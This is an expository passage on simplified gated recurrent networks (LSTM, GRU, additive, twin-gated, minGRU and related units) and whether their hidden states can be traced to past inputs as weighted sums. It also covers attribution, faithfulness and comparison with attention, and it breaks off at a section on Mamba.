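# Simplified recurrent networks and the tracing of their states to past inputs

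## Recurrent networks, gates and what it means to trace a state

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the frames of a video, one item at a time. After each item it updates a vector of numbers called its hidden state, which is all it carries forward from the items it has processed. The recurrent unit is the formula that computes the new state from the previous state and the current input. Every step uses the same unit with the same learned parameters, so a network of fixed size can handle a sequence of any length.

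Research on such networks goes back to the 1980s, and for several years in the 2010s they were the usual choice for processing language. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, largely replaced them. A Transformer stores every earlier item and computes, at each position, how much weight to give each one, an operation called attention. Storing every item takes a lot of memory on long texts, so recurrent layers have come back. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, name Qwen3.5, Granite-4.0-H, Nemotron-H and Kimi Linear as released language models that mix recurrent layers with a smaller number of attention layers. Three in four layers are recurrent in Qwen3.5, and 36 of 40 are recurrent in each of the two Granite models they study.

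A recurrent network's hidden state consists of hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers, so nobody can interpret it just by looking at it. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups proposed simplifying the recurrent unit until each state was a weighted sum of earlier inputs, so that anyone could trace the state back to those inputs. To assess this proposal, one has to know what they were simplifying and what they meant by "trace".

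### The simple recurrent network

The plainest recurrent unit, in the notation of Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, is

$$h_t = \tanh(W_{hh}h_{t-1} + W_{hx}x_t + b_h)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ (for a word, a list of numbers that represents it), $h_t$ is the hidden state, the $W$s are matrices of learned parameters and $b_h$ is a learned offset. The function tanh maps each entry to a value between −1 and 1, which keeps the state from growing without limit. It is also the unit's only non-linearity. Without it, the state would be a linear function of the inputs, however long the sequence.

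This unit is hard to train on long sequences. Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015), in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, explain why using a network with a single hidden unit that feeds back into itself through one weight $w$. If no further input follows the first, each step multiplies that input's remaining effect by $w$, so after fifty steps the factor is $w^{50}$. This is about 0.005 for $w = 0.9$ and about 117 for $w = 1.1$. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so applying tanh can only reduce these factors.

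Training uses the gradient to work out how to adjust each parameter, and the gradient shrinks or grows in the same way. These are called the vanishing and exploding gradient problems. In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) proposed a simple remedy for exploding gradients, which is to cap the gradient's size. Vanishing gradients are harder to deal with because the network gets almost no signal that an early word mattered to a late error. According to Lipton and colleagues, attempts in 1996 to train recurrent networks across long gaps did no better than random guessing.

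### Gates: the LSTM and the GRU

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory, or LSTM, in 1997 to deal with vanishing gradients. It keeps a separate memory cell $c_t$ and controls access to it with gates. A gate is a vector of values between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector entry by entry (written $\circ$). In its modern form, with a $W$ for each matrix that acts on the input and a $U$ for each that acts on the previous output, the unit computes

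$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)\\
c_t &= f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde c_t\\
h_t &= o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The parts have these jobs:

- The content vector $\tilde c_t$ is what the unit offers for storage. Its tanh bounds the entries and makes the content a non-linear function of the current input and the previous output.
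- The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of each entry of the content vector goes into the cell.
- The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each entry of the old cell stays there.
- The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of each entry of the cell the rest of the network receives.
- The sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so that a gate works as a fraction.
- The tanh around $c_t$ in the last line brings the cell, whose entries can grow well beyond 1, back into the range of an ordinary hidden unit.

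The fifth line counters vanishing gradients. It carries the old cell state into the new one through a single multiplication by $f_t$, so wherever $f_t$ stays close to 1, the old values remain almost unchanged after one step or a hundred. The 1997 design had no forget gate and multiplied the old cell state by a fixed factor of one. Felix Gers and colleagues added the forget gate in 2000 so that the network could learn to clear its memory. An LSTM has two vectors that could be called its hidden state. Tracing its state means tracing $c_t$, because $c_t$ stores the information and $h_t$ is a filtered copy.

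The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a leaner relative. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, designed it for a translation system, and in preliminary experiments they got no meaningful result from a plain tanh unit without gates. Its equations are

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})\\
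z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1})\\
\tilde h_t &= \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \circ h_{t-1}))\\
h_t &= z_t \circ h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \circ \tilde h_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The update gate $z_t$ acts as a forget gate and $1 - z_t$ as the input gate, so in each entry the weights on the old state and the new content vector $\tilde h_t$ sum to 1. (Some later papers swap the two, so their $z_t$ scales the new content.) The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state enters $\tilde h_t$. The sigmoids and the tanh have the same roles as in the LSTM, but the unit has no output gate and no separate cell.

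### Why the inputs are hard to recover

The LSTM's cell update only scales and adds, so $c_t$ can be expanded into a sum of all the earlier content vectors, each multiplied by gate values. Lee, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2017) write out this expansion in *Recurrent Additive Networks* and point out that each content vector depends on the previous state as well as on the current input. The expansion is therefore not a sum of inputs, which makes the cell harder to trace.

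When the LSTM reads "good" in the phrase "not good", it computes the content vector from the word "good" and from $h_{t-1}$, which already contains some information about "not". The term that the expansion assigns to "good" therefore combines information from both words, and they are combined before the unit stores anything.

One also cannot separate the contributions of the old state and the new word afterwards, because the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. Suppose that, in some entry, the old state and the new word each contribute 1. The result is tanh(2), about 0.96, whereas either alone would have given 0.76, and twice 0.76 is 1.52. One could assign half of the 0.96 to each, or assign 0.76 to the old state, because it was there first, and the remaining 0.20 to the word. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either division, and the network repeats the operation at every word.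 The GRU has the same problem, except where its reset gate is close to 0 and the content vector comes almost entirely from the current input.

### What a trace might tell

The usual name for a set of scores that credits an output to inputs is an attribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it for a function $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and a baseline $x'$: it is a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. The baseline stands for the absence of the input, for example a black image or, for text, vectors of zeros. They need one because to credit something with a result is to compare the result with what would have happened without it. (Researchers also attribute a model's behaviour to its training examples or to its internal parts, as *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric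 AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets out. Tracing a state concerns inputs only.)

The definition leaves open what "contribution" means. Some people who ask for a trace want to know what the state is made of, while others want to know what would alter it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a model of savings. Capital after ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, and someone has put \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second. The first investment makes up \$105,000 of the final \$115,000, but the capital is more sensitive to the second, where an extra dollar adds \$10 rather than \$1.05.

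*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) gives an example of how an input's contribution to the output can differ from the output's sensitivity to that input. Let $Y = \sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$, with both inputs at zero. The output is 1, all from the cosine term. Yet a small change in $X_2$ has almost no effect, since the cosine is flat at zero, while a small change in $X_1$ changes the output by nearly the same amount.

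In a linear model these differences are harmless, because one can convert either answer into the other. Deleting the first investment lowers the capital by exactly the \$105,000 it contributed. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this in a comparison of five attribution methods, one of which sets an input to zero and measures the change in the output. For every group of inputs, the scores add up to the effect of removing that group if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, and in that case all five methods agree.

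Outside linear models, even sensible methods of assigning credit to inputs disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Their own method, which averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input, gives all the credit to $x_1$. A rival method from the economics of cost-sharing gives each input half. They call the choice somewhat subjective. Much of the appeal of a state that is a weighted sum is the prospect of avoiding this choice.

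In a gated network, a word's contribution differs from the effect of changing it in how the gates are treated. The contribution is the term the word adds to the state, with every gate held at the value it took on that sentence. The effect is the difference that results from altering or removing the word and running the network again, which recomputes the gates.

A third goal is to find the procedure, meaning what the network does with its inputs, step by step. This is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes as the attempt to understand the computational mechanisms behind a network's abilities. For example, *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification* (2019) examines networks trained to judge whether a text is positive or negative, and finds an approximate line attractor in them. This is a line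 of states at which the network nearly comes to rest, and the network's position on it can hold a running score.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban. They found that certain channels of the hidden state hold the network's planned moves, and that the network extends these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, pruning them where they run into obstacles. A list of scores, one for each input, does not provide this kind of explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their own method does not address how inputs interact or what logic the network follows.

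### Faithful and plausible

Any of these kinds of trace can look right and still be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its result. An explanation can be one without the other. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction.

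They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is not. People would do better with this system because the highlights would look sensible only when the answer was correct, but none of the highlights would accurately explain what the model did. They rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness for this reason, and because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation.

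Erasure tests an explanation without relying on human taste. Deleting the inputs that the explanation ranks highest should change the model's decision, while deleting the lowest-ranked ones should not. Such tests have problems too, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, still describe empirical evaluation of attributions as a significant challenge. Jacovi and Goldberg think that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable and would rather measure degrees of it. They call inherent interpretability "a claim until proven otherwise" and make no exception for networks designed to be readable.

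### The argument in five premises

The case for simplified recurrent units rests mainly on two papers. One is that of Lee and colleagues, who propose the recurrent additive network. The other is Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Simplifying Neural Machine Translation with Addition-Subtraction Twin-Gated Recurrent Networks*, who propose a unit with still fewer parameters. Neither lays the argument out in steps, but it seems to need these:

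1. **Weighted sum.** In a suitably simplified unit, each hidden state is a weighted sum of the inputs so far. Both papers derive this from their equations.
2. **Weights as importance.** The weights in that sum show how much each input mattered to the state. Lee and colleagues write that one can trace each component of a state directly to the inputs that contributed most to it, and Zhang and colleagues that one can easily detect which earlier words affect the current state.
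3. **From state to output.** What holds for one state holds for what the whole network does. Lee and colleagues use the largest weight to pick out the earlier word with the "overall strongest influence in predicting the next word".
4. **Small cost.** The simplified network is about as capable as the one it replaces. Lee and colleagues report results on a par with LSTMs in language modelling, and Zhang and colleagues competitive results in translation.
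5. **Better than the alternative.** Someone who wants to understand a recurrent network does better to build a simplified one than to train an ordinary one and analyse it afterwards, for instance with probes, small classifiers that read properties off its hidden states.

The conclusion is that one should simplify the unit if one wants to know what the network is doing. The two papers discuss the fifth premise least. Zhang and colleagues call their network more interpretable than an LSTM or GRU, but they are comparing it with an ordinary network that nobody has analysed yet. Anyone deciding which network to build needs the stronger claim that the simplified network is easier to interpret even after the ordinary one has been analysed. Cynthia Rudin defended this claim more generally in 2018, arguing that models interpretable by design give more faithful explanations than later analysis of a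 black box can.

A present-day version of the argument concerns state-space models, a family of sequence models whose layers also update their state linearly once the input has fixed the coefficients. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, split the final state of a video classifier of this kind into one term for each patch of each frame, and conclude that the recurrence is "a direct source of interpretable evidence" for the model's predictions. Their method works on a trained model without modifying it. People use state-space models because they process long sequences efficiently, and being able to write their state as a sum is a by-product. The first three premises therefore apply almost unchanged, while the fourth becomes a question about what a whole family of models can do.

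## How removing gates and non-linearities leaves a weighted sum of inputs

Anyone can check the first premise by working through the equations. It holds exactly for several simplified units, though for one of them only in a version that the designers abandoned because training was unstable.

### From the LSTM to the additive network

Lee and colleagues derive the recurrent additive network from the LSTM in two steps. First they remove the output gate, so the unit's output becomes $h_t = g(c_t)$, where $g$ is either tanh or the identity function. They cite earlier experiments in which removing this gate made little difference.

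The second step changes more. The LSTM's content vector is $\tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$. Lee and colleagues delete the tanh, the previous output and the offset, which leaves a linear map of the current input:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\tilde c_t &= W_c x_t\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
c_t &= f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde c_t\\
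h_t &= g(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The two remaining gates are the same as in the LSTM, each still computed from the current input and the previous output with a sigmoid. If the input and the state have the same length, $W_c$ can also be removed, and the unit stores the raw input $x_t$. This simplest form has four weight matrices, two for each gate, compared with eight in the LSTM.

Lee and colleagues also derive the additive network from the GRU. They first rewrite the GRU in an equivalent form in which the reset gate acts as an output gate, then make the content linear and use the freed gate as a separate forget gate. Unlike the GRU's two weights, the additive network's gates need not sum to 1. The network did worse when they imposed this limit.

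### Unrolling the update

Suppose the state starts at zero. After the first input it is $c_1 = i_1 \circ \tilde c_1$. The second step multiplies that by $f_2$ and adds a new term, and the third step multiplies everything so far by $f_3$ and adds another:

$$
\begin{aligned}
c_2 &= f_2 \circ i_1 \circ \tilde c_1 + i_2 \circ \tilde c_2\\
c_3 &= f_3 \circ f_2 \circ i_1 \circ \tilde c_1 + f_3 \circ i_2 \circ \tilde c_2 + i_3 \circ \tilde c_3
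\end{aligned}
$$

Continuing in this way gives, for any $t$,

$$c_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} w_j^t \circ W_c x_j, \qquad w_j^t = i_j \circ f_{j+1} \circ f_{j+2} \circ \cdots \circ f_t$$

The weight of input $j$ is thus the input gate at step $j$ times every later forget gate up to the current step. The derivation is exact and uses only the fact that entry-by-entry multiplication distributes over addition.

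Each weight is a vector with a separate value between 0 and 1 for every entry of the state, so a word can persist in one entry and vanish from another. Each new step multiplies a weight by one more forget gate, so the weight can only fall as the sequence goes on. Once the unit has read two words, every later forget gate multiplies both of their weights, so within any one entry their ratio stays the same and the network cannot change which word has more weight.

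Levy and colleagues put the result in a compact form:

$$h_t = \text{OUTPUT}\Big(\sum_j w_j^t \circ \text{CONTENT}(x_j)\Big)$$

The functions OUTPUT and CONTENT do not depend on context, so context enters only through the weights. In an additive network, unlike in an LSTM, the content vector for "good" is the same in every sentence, and a preceding "not" can only change, through the input gate, how much of that vector the unit stores.

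### A three-step example

Consider a state with a single entry and a sequence of three inputs whose contents are 2, −1 and 1. Let the input gates be 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and the forget gates 0.8 at the second step and 0.5 at the third. Running the unit forwards gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
c_1 &= 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8\\
c_2 &= 0.8 \times 1.8 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0.94\\
c_3 &= 0.5 \times 0.94 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.27
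\end{aligned}
$$

The unrolled sum arrives at the same number from the other direction:

| Input | Content | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Sum | | | 1.27 |

The third input's weight is more than twice the first's, but their contributions are nearly equal because the first input has twice as much content. The order is the same on both measures only because of the numbers in this example. With the same gates, and therefore the same weights, a first content of 3 would raise the first input's contribution to 1.08, above the third's. Lee and colleagues choose the most influential earlier word by its weight alone, so their method would give the same answer in both cases.

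The second input has a positive weight, as all the inputs do, but it lowers the state. The three contributions are about 57, −20 and 63 per cent of the final 1.27. They add up to 100 per cent, although the first and third inputs together account for 120 per cent.

### Why an LSTM unrolls into something else

The LSTM's cell unrolls in the same way, with the same weights. What differs is the content. Written out in full for two inputs, with zero starting values and the offsets left out, the cell is

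$$c_2 = f_2 \circ i_1 \circ \tanh(W_c x_1) + i_2 \circ \tanh\big(W_c x_2 + U_c(o_1 \circ \tanh(i_1 \circ \tanh(W_c x_1)))\big)$$

The first input appears in both terms. The weight $i_2$ applies to the second content vector, which depends jointly on both inputs, and by the tenth step the content vector depends jointly on all ten inputs.

Some of the deletions that turn an LSTM into an additive network matter more for tracing than others. The previous output must be removed from the content vector so that the content depends on only one input. The tanh in the content can then stay, since each term of the sum still belongs to one input, though as a non-linear function of it. The output gate can also stay if $h_t = o_t \circ c_t$, because it scales every term of the sum by the same $o_t$.

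Removing only the non-linearities would give a different kind of sum. Balduzzi and Ghifary (2016), in *Strongly-Typed Recurrent Neural Networks*, unroll a plain recurrent network without its tanh, $h_t = V h_{t-1} + W x_t$, and get

$$h_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} V^{t-s} W x_s$$

This too is an exact sum with one term for each input, so each input's contribution can be computed. But the weights are now powers of a matrix, and each multiplication by $V$ mixes the entries of the state. If $V$ swaps two entries, whatever an input adds to the first entry moves to the second after one step and back to the first after two. Balduzzi and Ghifary compare adding up such terms to adding joules to volts. Gates avoid this mixing because they multiply the state entry by entry, so whatever an input adds to one entry stays in that entry.

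When $g$ is tanh, the additive network keeps one non-linearity, but it lies outside the update of $c_t$, so the sum for $c_t$ is still exact. The gates and the next layer receive $\tanh(c_t)$, which cannot be split between the inputs without an arbitrary choice. Setting $g$ to the identity avoids this problem, but Lee and colleagues found that version unstable on one of their three benchmarks and reported only the tanh version for it.

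### The addition-subtraction twin-gated network

Zhang and colleagues cut further. They argue that the two gates do not need matrices of their own if one gate adds the same two quantities that the other subtracts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
p_t &= W_x x_t, \qquad q_t = W_h h_{t-1}\\
i_t &= \sigma(p_t + q_t)\\
f_t &= \sigma(p_t - q_t)\\
h_t &= i_t \circ p_t + f_t \circ h_{t-1}
\end{aligned}
$$

The unit uses only two matrices, one to produce the vector $p_t$ and the other to produce $q_t$. The vector $p_t$ is the content and also enters both gates, while $q_t$ carries the history. Where $q_t$ is large and positive, the input gate opens and the forget gate closes, so the unit overwrites its old value. The unit keeps the old value and ignores the new one where $q_t$ is large and negative. Zhang and colleagues measured a correlation of −0.98 between the two gates over a translation test set.

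Using $p_t$ for both purposes restricts what the unit can write. Because of the sigmoid's shape, the two gates sum to more than 1 in entries where $p_t$ is positive and to less than 1 where it is negative. With $p_t = -3$, for example, a $q_t$ of 5 sets the input gate to 0.88 but the forget gate to almost 0, and a $q_t$ of 0 sets both to about 0.05. A strongly negative content can therefore enter the state only by erasing what was there. The second step of the numerical example could not occur in this unit, because its content was −1 but its gates, 0.5 and 0.8, sum to more than 1.

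Unrolling works as before. Zhang and colleagues write

$$h_t = i_t \circ W_x x_t + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} i_k \circ \Big(\prod_{l=1}^{t-k} f_{k+l}\Big) \circ W_x x_k \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^{t} g_k \circ W_x x_k$$

and call $g_k$ "an approximate weight". They do not explain why the last sign is "approximately equal". The algebra does not call for it. If $g_k$ stands for the product of gates in front of $W_x x_k$, and the state starts at zero, the two sides are equal. Perhaps they were thinking of a weight as a fixed coefficient, which $g_k$ is not, because the gates that make it up depend on the inputs, including $x_k$ itself.

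The translation system that used the unit introduces a more serious complication. Its decoder, the half that produces the translation, applies two twin-gated units in turn for each word. The first takes the previous word of the translation as its input. The second takes a summary of the source sentence, which an attention layer computes using the first unit's state. Half the terms in the decoder's sum therefore belong to summaries that already depend on what came before. The sum over the units' inputs is still exact, but it is no longer a sum over words, and the summaries reintroduce the dependence on the previous state that the simplified content had removed.

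### The lightweight network and its tanh

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *A Lightweight Recurrent Network for Sequence Modeling*, keep the twin gates but take the matrix off the history:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_k x_t + h_{t-1})\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_q x_t - h_{t-1})\\
h_t &= g(i_t \circ W_v x_t + f_t \circ h_{t-1})
\end{aligned}
$$

This unit has three matrices, one more than its predecessor, but all of them act on the input. A computer can therefore do these multiplications for the whole sequence in advance, leaving only entry-by-entry operations for the recurrence, which take little computation. Each entry of a gate now uses only the matching entry of the previous state.

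When $g$ is the identity, the state expands into a weighted sum of the inputs, and Zhang and Sennrich base their analysis of the network on that expansion. They report that with the identity, the values in the state grow at each step until training becomes unstable, so they use tanh instead. The tanh is inside the recurrence, so each step squashes everything stored so far.

With this update, the contents and gates of the three-step example give a state of $\tanh(1.8) \approx 0.95$ after the first input, about 0.25 after the second and about 0.73 after the third. The three contributions computed from the gates still add up to 1.27. Applying a single tanh to that total gives about 0.85, which still differs from the final state. The products of gates may still roughly indicate what the state holds, especially where its values stay small and tanh is nearly linear. But they are no longer the terms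 of an exact sum, so premise 1 fails for the network that Zhang and Sennrich recommend.

A variant built for translation drops the tanh and multiplies the new state by an output gate, which also keeps the values from exploding. Although it was introduced for other reasons, this version unrolls exactly into a weighted sum of inputs, because a gate only scales the state. Each weight includes the output gates as well as the forget gates.

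### Gates that read only the input

In all three of these units, the previous state influences the gates. Other work removes that link too, mostly for speed. If the gates depend only on the inputs, every coefficient of the recurrence is known before it starts, and a computer can calculate all the states in parallel.

Balduzzi and Ghifary proposed such a unit a year before the additive network. It has one gate and two matrices:

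$$f_t = \sigma(V x_t + b), \qquad h_t = f_t \circ h_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) \circ W x_t$$

They proved that its state is a weighted average of the vectors $W x_s$, with weights that depend on the sequence and sum to 1 when the starting state's remaining share is included. In 2024, Feng, Tung and colleagues simplified the GRU to the same unit in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, except for offsets and a gate equal to one minus this one. They call their version minGRU. Its companion, minLSTM, has separate input and forget gates and three matrices. On sequences of 512 items, they measured training steps for minGRU that were 175 times faster than a GRU's.

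The quasi-recurrent network (Bradbury, Merity and colleagues, *Quasi-Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2016) computes both gates and content from a short window of inputs. For a window of two, the content is $\tanh(W^1 x_{t-1} + W^2 x_t)$. The state is again an exact weighted sum, but each term belongs to a pair of neighbouring words. In "not good", the term for "good" combines both words, so the LSTM's problem returns on a small scale. The mixing stays within the window, whereas in an LSTM it reaches back to the start of the text.

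Bradbury and colleagues also give an early example of how updating each entry separately can make a network's states easier to interpret. They plotted the states of a network as it processed a film review. Most entries reset at the phrase "not exactly a bad story" and recovered some forty words later, when the reviewer recommended the film to everyone. They attribute this legibility to the lack of interaction between entries within a layer. However, they plotted a single review and the last of four layers, where the sum combines the outputs of earlier layers rather than single words.

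The simple recurrent unit (SRU) is often grouped with these designs, but whether it belongs there depends on whether the gates in a given version use the previous state. In the version used by *FastFusionNet* (2019), a question-answering system, the gates depend only on the current input. *Simple Recurrent Units for Highly Parallelizable Recurrence* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adds a term to each gate that multiplies the previous state, entry by entry, by a learned vector. In both versions, the content is linear and the weighted sum gives the state exactly.

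Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026) show in *The RNN Homunculus* that in units such as minGRU, whose gates depend only on the input, the product of the later forget gates is exactly the derivative of the final state with respect to an earlier state. If one entry of the state at step 3 changes slightly, the same entry of the final state changes by that amount times the product. If the gates also depend on the state, the change alters them too, and the product alone is no longer the derivative. Even with input-only gates, the result applies only to changes in a state, because changing an input word would also change the gates computed from that word.

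In a single layer of this kind, a word cannot affect how the layer stores later words, except within any input window the layer uses. For example, a minGRU layer that reads the words directly gives "good" the same content and the same input gate after "not" as after "very". Feng and colleagues rely on stacking to make up for this, since from the second layer on, the gates read the outputs of the layer below, which depend on earlier words. Such units remain in use, and *Minimal Convolutional RNNs Accelerate Spatiotemporal Learning* (2025) uses both minGRU and minLSTM for data that vary in space and time.

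### The units side by side

The matrix counts below leave out offsets and learned vectors. Zhang and colleagues thought two matrices was the fewest of any gated unit. They were right, but Balduzzi and Ghifary's earlier unit also had only two.

| Unit | Weight matrices | What is non-linear | What the gates read | What the state is an exact sum of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 8 | gates, content, output | input and previous output | content vectors that mix the input with earlier ones |
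| GRU | 6 | gates, content | input and previous state | content vectors that mix the input with earlier ones |
| Additive | 4, or 5 with a content matrix | gates; output in the tanh version | input and previous output | inputs, or linear maps of them |
| Twin-gated | 2 | gates | input and previous state | linear maps of inputs |
| Lightweight | 3 | gates, and the state update itself | input and previous state, without a matrix | nothing, unless tanh gives way to the identity |
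| Quasi-recurrent, one gate | 2 for each position in the window | gate, content | a window of inputs | non-linear functions of a window |
| SRU, 2018 version | 3 | gates | input and previous state, entry by entry | linear maps of inputs |
| Balduzzi and Ghifary's unit, minGRU | 2 | gate | current input | linear maps of inputs |

### How far the equality reaches

For the additive and twin-gated units, then, the first premise is true of a single layer processing a given sequence. The equality holds whatever values the gates take, so an untrained unit with random matrices satisfies it as well as a trained one does. It guarantees that the contributions add up to the state, but it is not by itself evidence that the network has learned to use its inputs sensibly.

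Each input's contribution is calculated with the gates fixed at their values for the given sequence. Replacing or removing a word can change those values, so we cannot work out the resulting state from the contributions alone.

Lee and colleagues' medium language model has 650 entries in each layer's state, so the last state after a thirty-word sentence has 19,500 separate weights in every layer, one for each entry and word. These are too many to read directly. To learn which words mattered, one has to reduce the weights to a single number for each word, and the algebra does not determine how.

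## Reading the weights as attention

The second premise is that the weights in the unrolled sum show how much each input mattered. Its defenders support it by comparing those weights to a Transformer's attention weights, which people already display in tables and read as a record of which inputs the model used.

### Attention tables and gated sums

In a Transformer, each position $i$ computes a query vector $q_i$, and each position $j$ supplies a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of the values:

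$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the keys. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is large when the query matches the key. The weights form a table with a row for each position that reads and a column for each position it reads from. Softmax takes exponentials and divides by their total, so the weights in each row are positive and sum to 1. In a language model the sums run only over the current and earlier positions. A layer usually has several attention heads, each of which computes its own table.

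The state of a simplified recurrent unit has the same form as the output of attention, with products of gates in place of the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ and content vectors in place of values. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their twin-gated network performs "forward unnormalized self-attention" over all previous positions, and conjecture that this partly explains why it translates well. Lee and colleagues call the additive network an unnormalised generalisation of attention that works on each component separately.

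Levy and colleagues are more guarded. They call the LSTM's memory cell a "cousin" of self-attention and list three differences:

- **One weight per entry.** Attention gives each earlier position a single number per head. A gated unit gives it a vector, with a separate weight for each entry of the state. Multi-head attention lies in between, since each head covers a group of entries.
- **No fixed total.** Each gated weight is at most 1, but their sum can grow as large as the number of words. In units with tied gates, such as the GRU, the weights do form an average.
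- **Accumulation step by step.** The unit updates one running sum, so its cost grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas attention's cost grows with the square. But because the weights can only fall, the unit favours nearby words.

Because the weights in an additive network need not sum to one, a row of them can't be read as shares. An attention weight of 0.4 is a 40 per cent share, so if one word's weight rises, the weights of others must fall. In an additive network, every word in a sentence could have a weight of 0.9 in the same entry, or every word could have a weight of 0.01.

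A Transformer computes an attention weight by comparing two positions directly, so it can give the third word a large weight at position 10, almost none at position 11 and a large one again at position 12. A gated weight is a product of gates and involves no such comparison. The recurrent unit's "attention" to a word is therefore closer to a measure of how well the word has been retained in memory than to a search for relevant words.

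### Arrows between words

The evidence that these weights are interpretable consisted, at first, of a few pictures. For each word in a sentence, Lee and colleagues drew an arrow to one earlier word, chosen by

$$v_t = \operatorname*{argmax}_{j} \; \max_{m} \; w_j^t(m)$$

For each word, Lee and colleagues took the largest entry of each earlier word's weight vector and picked the word for which this entry was greatest. They showed the results for four English sentences, with arrows between each word and the one picked. The arrows linked verbs to their arguments and nouns in relative clauses to the nouns they modify, sometimes over long distances. Lee and colleagues describe the picture as only a glimpse of what the network captures.

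Zhang and colleagues drew similar arrows for one German sentence from a translation test set. Their system splits rare words into pieces, and one arrow joined the two pieces of "unglücklichen" (unhappy). Another linked "Parteien" (parties) to "unglücklichen", the adjective that modifies it. Zhang and colleagues say that each arrow goes to the word with the highest weight, but they don't explain how they turned a vector of 1,000 weights into one number.

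In these pictures, gate products sometimes single out a word that a linguist would also have chosen. Neither paper counts how often this happens over a test set or compares the arrows with a simple rule such as always pointing to the previous word, and readers cannot tell how typical the chosen sentences are.

Under Lee and colleagues' rule, each arrow also depends on the weight in a single entry of the state, out of 650 in their medium-sized model. The chosen word may have almost no weight in the other 649. Since gates can come very close to 1, several words may each have a weight near 1 in some entry, and a tiny difference then determines which of them gets the arrow.

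Most importantly, neither analysis removes the indicated word to see whether the prediction changes. Zhang and colleagues write that the prediction of "Parteien" relies heavily on "unglücklichen", which is a claim about what would happen if the adjective were changed. One could test this by deleting or replacing the adjective, running the decoder again, and comparing the probability of "Parteien" with its probability after changing some other word instead.

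Levy and colleagues gave a somewhat more informative picture by shading a full table of weights for the same kind of simplified LSTM trained on two tasks. The shading showed the length of each weight vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The language model soon forgot common function words and kept rare words that signalled the topic. The parser, which works out grammatical structure, was more likely to keep function words and tended to keep the head word of a phrase until the phrase ended. Each pattern suits its task, and the unit's design alone could not explain the difference between them. However, these patterns were read by eye from a few tables.

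### The implicit attention of a Mamba layer

Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, a state-space model, in 2023. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) renewed the comparison with attention by deriving an attention table from S6, Mamba's central layer.

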